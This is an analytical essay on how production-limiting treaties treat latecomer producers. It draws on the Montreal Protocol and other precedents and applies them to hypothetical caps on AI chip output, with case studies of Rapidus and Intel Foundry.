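# Differentiated treatment and growth allowances for latecomers in supply-limiting treaties

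## What does a production freeze do to those who start late?

A supply-limiting treaty is an agreement between governments to limit how much of something the world makes or emits. Governments have signed such treaties for battleships, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and sulphur dioxide. The easiest rule to write is a freeze at current levels, which favours whoever started first. No treaty now caps the output of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), but the same problem would arise if one ever did.

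A cap limits total output without setting each producer's share. A freeze holds each producer to its own output in a chosen past period, which also limits the total. A baseline is the past output or formula from which treaty officials calculate a producer's limit. An incumbent is a country or firm that already produces at scale when the limit takes effect, and a latecomer is one that produces little or nothing then but plans to produce more.

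### Three producers under one rule

Suppose country A makes 80 units a year, country B makes 20 and country C makes none. C has a half-built factory meant to make 10 a year. Under a freeze, the limits are 80, 20 and 0, so C's factory cannot run for as long as the treaty lasts.

Allowing every producer the same percentage growth does nothing for C, because each limit is the producer's baseline multiplied by one plus the growth rate, and C's baseline is zero. At 10 per cent growth, A's limit rises to 88, B's rises to 22, and C's stays at 0. The gap between A and B widens from 60 units to 66, while their market shares stay the same. Equal percentage cuts also leave C at zero and the shares unchanged. A 30 per cent cut gives limits of 56, 14 and 0.

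The choice of period matters even among producers that already have a baseline. If B made 10 units, then 15, then 20 over the last three years, averaging those years gives B a baseline of 15, a quarter below its current output. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, objected on these grounds to identical percentage cuts in greenhouse gases from 1990. Emissions in the former communist economies had already fallen far below 1990 levels because their industries had restructured, so the same target would not have required equal sacrifice from all countries. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, noted that a uniform 30 per cent cut can demand very different quantities and efforts from different states.

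### Ways to ease a freeze

Differentiated treatment means different duties, dates or help for different parties under one agreement. A growth allowance is a narrower term for permission to produce more than a plain freeze would allow. Cullet's *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* surveys the forms of differentiated treatment in environmental treaties, including unequal commitments, delays, aid and technology, to which production limits add a few more.

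- A grace period is a fixed delay before the limit binds a party. C could open its factory and run it for, say, ten years, the delay that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave to developing countries.
- A later baseline measures the latecomer's output in a year after its plant has opened. C then has a reason to run the plant flat out in that year, since every extra unit raises its limit for good.
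- Construction credit adds to a baseline the output of plants that a producer is already building or has contracted for. C would get 10 units for its half-built factory, and a rival with only a plan would get nothing.
- A set-aside holds back part of a capped total for new entrants. With a cap of 100 and 10 units in reserve, A and B share 90 and C can apply for the rest.
- A fixed growth rate lets the latecomer expand by a stated amount each year. For a producer starting from zero the amount has to be in units, or in points of the world total, because a percentage of its own output gives it nothing.
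- An exemption puts a party, or every producer below some size, outside the limit. It gives the latecomer the most freedom, and it leaves everyone else least sure of what the total will be.
- Money pays the latecomer to stay small or to switch to a substitute. The Montreal and Kyoto agreements both tie such payments to incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before.
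- Technology transfer supplies equipment, licences or know-how, so that the latecomer can make something the treaty does not limit. By Cullet's account governments have kept up aid payments fairly steadily, while technology transfer remains largely an unfulfilled promise.

Giving C money and technology is differentiated treatment, but it is not a growth allowance, because it does not raise C's production limit above zero. It may still make C content with that limit.

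### Raising the total or dividing it

If C is to have its 10 units, they have to come from somewhere.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 per cent growth for all | 88 | 22 | 0 | 110 |
| 10 units for C, on top of the freeze | 80 | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| 10 units for C, out of the incumbents' shares | 72 | 18 | 10 | 100 |

Ten units of equal growth and a ten-unit allowance for latecomers on top of the freeze loosen the limit by the same amount and differ only in who receives the units. An incumbent that accepts equal growth but rejects the allowance as a threat to the treaty's purpose is defending its market share.

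Raising the total is easier to negotiate because A and B keep everything they have, but the extra output harms whatever the limit was meant to protect. Ten per cent more may be tolerable if the harm grows gradually with output, but it could defeat the treaty if there is a threshold somewhere around 100. Dividing the existing total keeps the limit intact, but A and B will resist because they would have to idle working plants.

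A set-aside always divides the total allowed output without raising it. Grace periods and exemptions usually raise the total, and nobody knows in advance by how much unless the drafters also limit output during the grace period or under the exemption. Construction credits, later baselines and growth rates raise the total if the treaty sets only individual limits. If the treaty also caps the total, each unit they give one party comes out of another party's limit.

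Latecomers can grow while the total shrinks if incumbents make large enough cuts. Stone cites a 1988 European directive on sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants. It required Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to cut emissions by 70 per cent from 1980 levels by 2003. Over the same period, it allowed Greece to raise its emissions by 6 per cent, Ireland by 25 per cent and Portugal by 79 per cent.

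### The argument from fairness

International environmental lawyers discuss this under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all states share a duty but their obligations differ. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, traces the principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration, which based developed countries' special responsibility on the pressure they put on the global environment and the technology and money they control.

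Responsibility for past harm is the most disputed ground for differentiated treatment. Developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide released by fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. Yet the negotiators of the climate treaties deliberately avoided linking those emissions to responsibility. In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice took into account historical as well as current emissions, alongside each state's present capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani regards this as a real advance, though the Court left open whether the principle of differentiated responsibility is binding in its own right.

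Ability to pay is much less controversial. Need is harder to justify, because it requires a treaty about one good to correct inequalities that the treaty did not create. Cullet defends this on the grounds that identical rules give unjust results where states are deeply unequal, and that most of the world will not regard such rules as legitimate. He also quotes Stone's objection: even if the rich owe the poor something, why excuse the poor from efficient environmental standards when ordinary aid would be more direct? For production, the question is whether C would take the cash value of ten units instead of the units. If C wants income, it probably should. If C wants the industry itself, for security or to keep its engineers, cash is a poor substitute.

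Incumbents can also make a fairness claim based on long use. Adverse possession gives land to a long-standing occupier, and Stone recalls the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's explanation for the rule, that people deeply resent losing what they have treated as theirs for years. A freeze gives that feeling legal force. Stone counters with an argument that doesn't depend on early industrialisers being at fault. They used up the available room, so latecomers face tighter limits and higher costs, and the early industrialisers may owe compensation for the difference. The argument applies almost unchanged to an output limit, since A's 80 units are a large part of the reason for the limit.

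It is also the only one of these arguments that a rich latecomer can comfortably use. The most likely latecomers in AI chips outside China are Rapidus and Intel Foundry, which are based in Japan and the United States, and neither country can claim to be poor. Differentiation has also sometimes favoured the strong. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, another of Stone's examples, gave the largest tonnages to the strongest navies.

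### The argument from participation

The other argument for special treatment rests on the need to get states to join, not on justice. As Barrett (1994) stressed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so each state has to find membership worthwhile. Under a plain freeze, C gives up its factory and gets only whatever general benefit the limit brings, and it is free to stay out.

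A growth allowance for a latecomer can leave total output lower than if the latecomer stays outside the treaty. When only some countries restrict an activity, business moves to the others and their output rises, which Barrett calls trade leakage. Suppose A and B freeze their combined output at 100 units, and C, outside the treaty, builds 30 units of capacity to serve the customers they turn away. World output is then 130. If the treaty had offered C its 10 units and C had accepted, world output would be 110.

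This argument depends on whether C could really build those 30 units. A latecomer that has to buy its machines from the incumbents' side has little to threaten with, and an incumbent that knows this will offer it less.

According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol while it planned to expand its production of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking because treaty members could not trade with it, and after members had promised to help pay for the phase-out. This fits the argument, but we cannot tell from this case what the promised funding would have done without the trade limits.

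French and Rajamani hold that differential treatment is the best way to secure universal participation. But Stone cites a 2003 paper by Francesco Bosello and colleagues, who found it intuitive that fairer burden-sharing would bring more countries into a climate agreement but knew of no substantial analysis showing that it would.

The terms that secure participation can also differ from the fair ones, because bargaining outcomes depend on leverage rather than need. Stone's example is the ozone talks. Thinning ozone most endangers light-skinned people at high latitudes, so the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Australia pressed hardest for a fast phase-out. India and China were less vulnerable and held out for compensation, which the more vulnerable countries paid. A poor country with no prospect of building a factory has a strong claim to fair treatment but almost nothing to bargain with.

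### The case against special treatment

The main objection is that allowances weaken the limit. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a substantial change in behaviour. In Barrett's analysis, trying to achieve one of these usually makes the others harder to achieve. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon sinks, such as forests, before they would ratify. Granting this credit increased participation but reduced the treaty's effect.

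Cullet replies that the treaty should be compared with having no agreement, since the ideal treaty was never available. That is a good reply, but it justifies only as much allowance as the latecomer needed to join. Nobody can observe that amount, and the latecomer has an incentive to exaggerate it.

Allowances are also hard to take back. Ending a party's special treatment once it no longer qualifies, known as graduation, requires a test for who qualifies, and treaties have often lacked one. Rajamani observes that the climate treaties contain no specific criteria for any of their categories of states. The Court said in 2025 that a country's status as developed or developing can change, but it gave no rule for deciding when.

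Even a written deadline may be extended. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, bound developed countries from 1996 and gave the least developed countries until 2006. Members later extended that deadline to 2013, and then to 2021. Cullet sees the extensions as a growing recognition that the poorest countries had little to gain from the agreement. He may be right, but an incumbent asked to accept a "temporary" allowance will notice that the deadline was extended.

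Special treatment can also encourage parties to game the rules. The economist Timothy Swanson, whom Stone cites, would grant it only for traits that a party will not change to qualify, such as its latitude. Starting late does not quite meet that test. A government that expects a freeze can pour foundations and sign contracts to qualify, which makes construction credit the easiest of the eight to abuse.

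Factories raise a further difficulty because they can keep operating after the permission to build them ends. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, recommends stricter control of chipmaking equipment than of chips. Chips typically last a few years, but a plant can make them for many, and a country could join the treaty, build up its industry and then withdraw.

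### Why the question would arise for AI chips

Governments are nowhere near a cap on AI chips. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable. Trump and President Xi did agree that November to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

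Limits on chip output exist only as proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions a cap on the number of chips produced as one rule inspectors could check at a fabrication plant. The most detailed draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would restrict the training of AI systems and track new chips but let production continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for even these measures does not yet exist.

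A cap would at least be practical to monitor, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips below twenty. But a freeze would be unusually lopsided, because so few plants would hold nearly the whole baseline and every other country or firm planning to make AI chips would be in C's position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not sign any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A freeze at today's chip output would raise the problem of permanent second place for China and for some of America's allies.

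## Which chipmakers would be latecomers, and what would proposed AI limits do to them?

Rapidus and Intel Foundry are trying to become leading-edge foundries. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. TSMC of Taiwan leads the business, with Samsung of South Korea some way behind.

Rapidus has not yet made a chip for sale, so a freeze would set its limit at zero whichever chips the drafters counted. Intel has huge plants but fills them almost entirely with its own processors. Its limit could be very large or close to zero, depending on whether the drafters counted all advanced chips or only those for AI.

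### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation in commercial production. (The name no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip.) The process comes from IBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn it, and about 80 later returned to adapt it for production at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

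Rapidus's pilot line at Chitose began running in April 2025. It prints circuits on wafers, the silicon discs that a plant later cuts into chips, using extreme ultraviolet light scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In December 2024, ASML delivered the first such scanner in Japan fit for mass production. Rapidus has no other plant to use if the process fails at Chitose.

The Japanese state is paying for most of the Rapidus project. Research aid had reached 2.354 trillion yen by April 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports that the government had also bought 250 billion yen of shares by June and planned roughly another 300 billion in subsidies. In August the industry ministry asked for money to buy more shares. Japan's three largest banks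 plan to lend about 2 trillion yen, and the ministry's guarantee covers around 80 per cent of that, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*.

| Form of support | Yen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research aid | 2.354 trillion | Approved |
| Further subsidy | about 300 billion | Planned |
| Shares | 250 billion | Bought |
| More shares | 150 billion | In the fiscal 2027 budget request |
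| Loan guarantees | about 1.6 trillion | Planned |

If all of it goes ahead, the state will have about 4.65 trillion yen at stake, close to the roughly 5 trillion Rapidus needs to reach stable production. Private companies had put in much less; 32 of them invested a total of 167.6 billion yen in the February 2026 funding round.

The government is also the largest shareholder, and a "golden share" lets it veto major decisions. It normally holds only 11.5 per cent of the votes, but if the company gets into trouble that rises to 40 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026), or roughly 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. A public agency owns the buildings and equipment and leases them to Rapidus. In talks on a cap, Japan would therefore be bargaining over a factory that it largely paid for. Its industry minister has called the project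 a national undertaking that must succeed, and the government seems unlikely to accept a limit of zero.

#### The memory problem

Rapidus's first 2-nanometre transistors worked in July 2025, but its memory cells reportedly do not work. Every advanced processor contains blocks of static random-access memory (SRAM), which keep data close to the circuits that use it. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors, and an advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of cells. If one transistor in a million is faulty, 100 million cells will contain about 600 faulty transistors. Spare cells can replace some of the faulty ones, but a process that produces working single transistors can still fail to produce working memory.

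People familiar with the project said in November that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, according to *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule, and missing that date put it at least months behind. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also wrote that the company's transistors work but that building memory from them is much harder.

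Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The SRAM story comes from unnamed insiders. Rapidus could weaken it by publishing its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, but had not done so as of August.

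#### The delay to AI chips

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus delayed its high-performance chips for AI data centres, the ones that matter most here. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that they will not reach full-scale production until fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus had planned to start making them at the same time as its standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, which are still due in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028).

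Rapidus now expects to deliver its standard process design kit as early as the start of 2027 and its high-performance kit around 2028. Customers need such a kit, which describes what a foundry's process can make, before they can design chips for that foundry. A Rapidus spokesperson told Reuters that the delay arose because potential customers wanted higher specifications as AI advanced so fast, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

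But the Nikkei report also described trouble with manufacturing. According to 环球网's fuller Chinese summary, *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), Rapidus still has problems with the techniques it needs for stable mass production, and improvements to its memory cells are well behind schedule. Both explanations can be true, but the manufacturing trouble matters more for a treaty, because a firm with such problems needs more research into how to make chips, and some proposals would restrict that research.

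#### Capacity and customers

Rapidus plans to start about 6,000 wafers a month and reach around 25,000 within a year. Its cost per wafer depends on that growth, since depreciation is the same whether the plant is full or half empty. If Rapidus equipped its Chitose plant for 25,000 wafers a month and a treaty allowed it only 6,000, the fixed cost per wafer would be more than four times what it would be at full capacity.

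It is unclear whether customers want 25,000 wafers a month. Rapidus's chief executive said in February 2026 that it was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices. Tom's Hardware reported that none had signed a volume order by August.

The work Rapidus does have relies on public money. It is to make trial image-processing chips for Canon and for a Japanese unit of the American design company Synopsys. Design & Reuse's *Rapidus to Make Chips for Canon, Synopsys on Trial* (2026) reports that a state agency plans to cover two-thirds of the cost. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) reports that Fujitsu and IBM Japan are developing AI chips with state subsidies and will probably have Rapidus make them. An incumbent could fairly point out that a cap cannot take away sales Rapidus would not have made anyway. Japan could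 answer that customers rarely commit to a plant before it works, and that few would commit to one that a treaty might close.

#### What a freeze would leave

A baseline using 2026 wafer starts would be zero for Rapidus, and one using fiscal 2027 would be small. If the plant started 6,000 wafers a month for the last six months of that year, its baseline would be 36,000 wafers. That is 12 per cent of the 300,000 it would start each year at its planned rate of 25,000 a month.

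Those 36,000 wafers would also carry standard chips. If the treaty counted only chips for AI data centres, the fiscal 2027 baseline would still be zero, though it might have been above zero before the December announcement.

### Intel Foundry

Intel has made chips for more than fifty years and has large plants in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel. Its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, went into volume production in late 2025, at first for Intel's own laptop processors. Intel announced Microsoft as a customer for 18A in February 2024 and a chip for Amazon Web Services that September, but making chips for other companies has remained a small part of its business.

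Intel reports its foundry as a separate division that charges the rest of the company for wafers. In 2025 the division took in almost $18 billion, nearly all of it from Intel's own product groups, and lost about $10 billion. Developing a new process costs billions whether or not other companies use it, and outside orders would help spread that cost. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A, the process after 18A, if it could not find a major outside customer.

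Like Rapidus, Intel is partly owned by its government. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take just under 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, funded from grants it had promised but not yet paid. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel's share of the foundry business falls below 51 per cent. That term suggests the government cares whether Intel keeps its factories.

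Intel's limit under a freeze would depend on what the treaty counted. If it counted every wafer from an advanced process, Intel would be one of the largest incumbents. It could then move wafers from laptop processors to AI chips without exceeding its limit, so the world's output of AI chips could rise under a treaty meant to hold it down. Drafters who foresaw this would count only specialised AI chips, known as accelerators. Intel's baseline would then be very small, because TSMC makes even Gaudi 3, an accelerator that Intel designed.

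So Intel would be a latecomer under the stricter definition, though an unusual one. It has buildings, machines and a working process but few outside orders, whereas Rapidus still has to show that it can make the product at all.

### Limits for firms or limits for countries

Both cases also depend on whether a limit applies to a company or to a country. TSMC already makes older kinds of chips at Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and is building a second plant there. It has twice upgraded its plans for the second plant, which is now due to produce 3-nanometre chips around 2028. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

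If limits applied to firms, TSMC could move part of its allowance from Taiwan to Kumamoto or Arizona. Japan and the United States would gain domestic production, but Rapidus would stay at zero and Intel close to zero. If limits applied to countries, TSMC's second Kumamoto plant would also be a latecomer, and Japan would have to choose between a proven foreign company and its own unproven one.

Much depends on what the two governments want for their money. If Japan mainly wants a supply of chips that does not depend on Taiwan, TSMC's plant in Kumamoto provides much of that with far less technical risk than Rapidus. If it wants a Japanese company that knows how to make them, only Rapidus can provide that. Japan's public spending suggests that it wants both.

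### Presumptions about chips and equipment

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) controls what countries may sell one another and what engineers may study, but it sets no production quotas. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

The draft could make it easy for Japan to buy AI chips but very hard to start making them, because sales of chips between parties carry a presumption of approval and sales of chipmaking equipment do not. A Japanese data centre buying chips from Taiwan would get them unless someone showed a reason to refuse, while a Japanese plant buying a lithography scanner from the Netherlands would have to show why it should have one.

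This would hurt Rapidus more than Intel. Rapidus still has to equip Chitose for mass production, and the Japanese government plans to buy tools for it through fiscal 2027 and 2028. If the treaty took effect before those tools arrived, Rapidus could be left with a pilot line and a large, mostly empty building. Rapidus also hopes to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips around 2029. Its partner imec, a Belgian research institute, says that printing the finest layers of such chips in a single exposure requires a newer, more powerful type of ASML scanner. Intel installed its first in Oregon in 2024.

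An equipment rule of this sort can therefore have much of the effect of a freeze without any quotas. Firms that already have their machines keep them, and everyone else needs permission to get them. Incumbents would also need permission to expand, but they would already be in full production when they applied.

### Why a research limit could stop an unfinished process

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better ways to make AI chips. This would hold back Rapidus more than TSMC, even though it applies to both, because TSMC already has a working 2-nanometre process and Rapidus is still trying to develop one.

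A chipmaking process has hundreds of steps. To refine it, engineers run wafers through it, test the chips, trace faults to particular steps, adjust those steps and repeat. This can take years and continues after sales begin, because early yields are usually poor. Rapidus has made this refinement its selling point. It processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches and feeds the data from each into AI models, which it says will raise yields faster. If a treaty classed this work as research on better fabrication, Rapidus would lose its main advantage and its means of fixing the SRAM.

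The value of a production quota would also depend on yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips. An experienced foundry with a yield of 70 per cent gets 42 working chips, and a newcomer with a yield of 20 per cent gets 12. With the same quota of 25,000 wafers a month, the first makes 1.05 million chips and the second 300,000. Normally the newcomer closes most of that gap by learning. Under a strict research limit it could not, so equal quotas would produce unequal output for as long as the treaty lasted. If the newcomer could not make working memory chips at all, its quota would be worthless.

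The effect on Rapidus would depend on how the limit defines "better". If it means better than anything in the world, Rapidus could continue, because TSMC and Samsung have already done what it is trying to do. Such a limit might even help Rapidus, which is about two years behind, because TSMC would have to stop at its present generation while Rapidus tried to catch up. If "better" means better than what a firm can already do, Rapidus would have to stop where it is, with working transistors but no working memory.

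Intel faces less risk under either reading. It could keep selling 18A chips, although the strict reading might stop it from raising yields. Either reading could end work on 14A, which would matter if outside customers were waiting for 14A and had no interest in 18A.

The generous reading would be harder to police. An engineer trying to raise the yield of a 2-nanometre process uses much the same machines and measurements as one developing the next generation, and an inspector in the plant would struggle to tell which work was being done. A treaty could allow work on yield under supervision, or let a latecomer license a finished process from an incumbent. Licensing would not remove the problem, though, because the latecomer would still have to get the process working in its own plant. Rapidus, which started from IBM's process, has spent several years trying to do this.

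### The security case against new producers

The MIRI paper's stricter rule for equipment is a response to the risk that a country will build up its industry and then withdraw. A country that buys a million AI chips and withdraws has only those million chips. If it instead has a plant that starts 25,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 chips on each wafer, and half the chips work, it can make 750,000 working chips a month and pass a million in the second month.

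The same worry is more serious for research, because nobody can take back what several hundred engineers have learned. By contrast, inspectors can count scanners, and an agreement can, at least in principle, require a country to return them.

The argument against granting an allowance is strong for a country that could run the whole supply chain alone, but weaker for Japan. Rapidus depends on ASML for scanners and spare parts and on IBM for its process. AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, a separate kind of chip that Rapidus does not make. If Japan left the treaty, the remaining parties could cut off much of this support, and output at Rapidus's Chitose plant would probably fall long before the plant wore out. Refusing Intel an allowance would do little to stop a future American government from withdrawing, because the United States already has advanced plants.

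Incumbents can withdraw too, and they would leave with far more capacity than any latecomer, so the withdrawal argument supports limits on every plant, old and new. It justifies singling out newcomers only if each extra country able to make AI chips adds a separate risk of breakout, beyond the risk from how much it could produce. That assumption is reasonable, but a government that has just spent trillions of yen on a factory will notice that it favors incumbents.

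Security is also why Japan and the United States are building these plants. Japan designated semiconductors a critical material in 2022 for economic security reasons, and both governments worry about relying heavily on Taiwan, which China claims. A treaty that kept new producers out would make withdrawal less dangerous, but it would also preserve that dependence, which could make withdrawal more tempting. If a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, countries without plants would have a strong reason to break the treaty just when the lost supply was hardest to replace.

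Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025) suggests controlling access to chips through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

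This agreement treats countries according to how they regulate AI, regardless of when their factories opened. Japan could qualify by passing and enforcing the right laws. Rapidus would lose customers in countries that did not qualify, but the import rule would not stop it from finishing its manufacturing process or running its plant at full capacity.

Because the agreement only governs who may buy, it also does not guarantee Rapidus or Intel room to grow. If governments later added a cap on output, they would still have to decide how to divide it among chipmakers. The MIRI draft leaves that question open too, since it sets no quotas from which to exempt a latecomer or reserve a share for one.

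Belfield's rule could also push some countries towards making their own chips. A government that fails certification, or doubts that it will always pass, has a new reason to want a plant at home. Buyers would have less need for their own plants if they could count on a supply of chips even after changes of government in the countries that make them.

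## How did the Montreal Protocol let developing countries keep growing?

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, 24 countries signed a first version of the treaty that aimed to halve CFC use. The negotiators had argued hard over whether developing countries should face limits at all. They settled on the same limits with a "grace period", according to the United Nations Environment Programme's history, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012).

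Article 5 of the Protocol sets out that grace period, and officials call the qualifying countries "Article 5 parties". It is the nearest precedent for letting latecomers expand under a production limit, because it covered chemical plants as well as their customers. But the limit it postponed soon became a ban, and most users could buy substitutes by the time the ban took effect.

### Who qualified, and what they could do

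To qualify under *Article 5*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, a party had to be a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals the Protocol first controlled. These were CFCs and a family of fire-fighting gases called halons. A country could qualify on the day it joined or at any time before 1 January 1999. The Protocol does not define a developing country, so the parties agreed a list at their first meeting in 1989.

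The Protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a common foam-making gas. It counts production and consumption separately, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A tonne made in India and sold to Kenya therefore counts towards India's production and Kenya's consumption.

A qualifying country, known as an Article 5 party, could wait ten years before each limit applied to it. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC consumption from July 1989, so Article 5 parties had until July 1999. In the meantime, they could increase their consumption, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

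The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person was generous. The United States used about 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, or 1.5 kilograms per person. China had about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, so its ceiling was around 360,000 tonnes, nearly the American total. The ceiling also applied only to consumption. Article 5 gave developing countries a ten-year delay to meet their "basic domestic needs", but set no numerical limit on their production during that time.

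When the delay ended, each Article 5 party got a baseline for CFC consumption, which was its annual average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The same formula applied separately to production. The per-person figure mattered little for consumption, because a country that had stayed under 0.3 kilograms every year would average less than that anyway. Industrial countries had to use their 1986 levels. An Article 5 party could therefore build plants for a decade after the signing, and most of that growth would raise its limit.

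### China's limit in numbers

China's CFC consumption averaged 57,819 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). That is about 0.05 kilograms per person, far below the per-person ceiling, so the average became the baseline to which the schedule of limits applied.

| Period | Rule | China's limit (tonnes of CFCs) |
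|---|---|---|
| Until June 1999 | 0.3 kg per person | about 360,000, including halons |
| July 1999 to 2004 | 100% of baseline | 57,819 |
| 2005 and 2006 | 50% | 28,909 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 15% | 8,673 |
| From 2010 | 0% | 0 |

China had used roughly half as much in 1986. If the drafters had given it the same base year as the United States, its 1999 limit would have been about 29,000 tonnes, and it would have had to cut its CFC use by about half at once.

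The dates in the table come from a schedule that the parties adopted in London in 1990, with ten years added. That schedule would have ended CFC use in industrial countries in 2000. In 1992 those countries brought their deadline forward to 1996, while Article 5 parties kept theirs at 2010, so the delay grew from ten years to fourteen.

Countries had a strong incentive to increase their use in the baseline years. If China had used one extra tonne in 1996, its baseline, a three-year average, would have risen by a third of a tonne. The limit stayed at the full baseline for five and a half years, at half of it for two years and at 15 per cent for three, which adds up to almost seven years' worth of baseline. The extra tonne would therefore have allowed China to use about 2.3 more tonnes later. It is hard to tell from the totals how many countries inflated their use for this reason, because rising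 incomes also pushed up demand in those years.

### Extra production by industrial countries

Most developing countries had no CFC plant, and a delay in limiting their use would have meant little if their suppliers had stopped selling. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) dealt with this by letting industrial countries make extra. From the start of the freeze a producer could exceed its 1986 output by up to 10 per cent, provided the extra went to the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties or came from moving production between countries to save money. (A separate clause let some industrial countries count plants they were already building.)

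After industrial countries stopped making CFCs for themselves in 1996, they could still make them for Article 5 parties, at first up to 15 per cent of the 1986 level. The parties later replaced that limit with each producer's average output for Article 5 parties in 1995 to 1997. They then cut the allowance to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010, so that supply fell roughly in step with the buyers' own limits. An Article 5 party that could not get enough CFCs could ask the other parties to act.

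The allowance was large compared with the demand. Industrial countries made about 1.02 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, so the 15 per cent allowance came to about 152,000 tonnes. Article 5 parties together used 165,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997 and made 109,000 themselves, so the remaining 56,000 tonnes or so had to come from industrial countries.

This rule was a growth allowance for incumbents, though its drafters justified it by the needs of latecomers. One practical advantage was that a country that could import CFCs had less reason to build a plant it would soon have to close. A cap on AI chips could copy the rule by letting TSMC make extra chips for Japanese buyers, but that would not help the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus.

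### Growth and then closure

China's CFC use doubled between 1986 and the baseline years. India's growth was mainly in production. It made only a few thousand tonnes a year when the Protocol was signed, and two of its four producers, SRF and Gujarat Fluorochemicals, opened their plants around 1989. By 1995 to 1997 India made about 22,600 tonnes a year and used about 6,700, so it exported most of its output. A plain freeze in 1987 would have kept factories like these small or prevented them.

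World production still fell steeply because industrial countries cut many times more than the latecomers added. Even after their growth, Article 5 parties made only about 11 per cent as much as industrial countries had made in 1986. If incumbents merely froze their output under a cap on AI chips, no cuts would offset the latecomers' growth.

In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) wrote that in 1999 it was still an open question whether large developing countries would refuse to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. She thought a refusal was a greater danger than smuggling. She attributed this danger to the terms that had persuaded those countries to join, but doubted that there had been a reasonable alternative.

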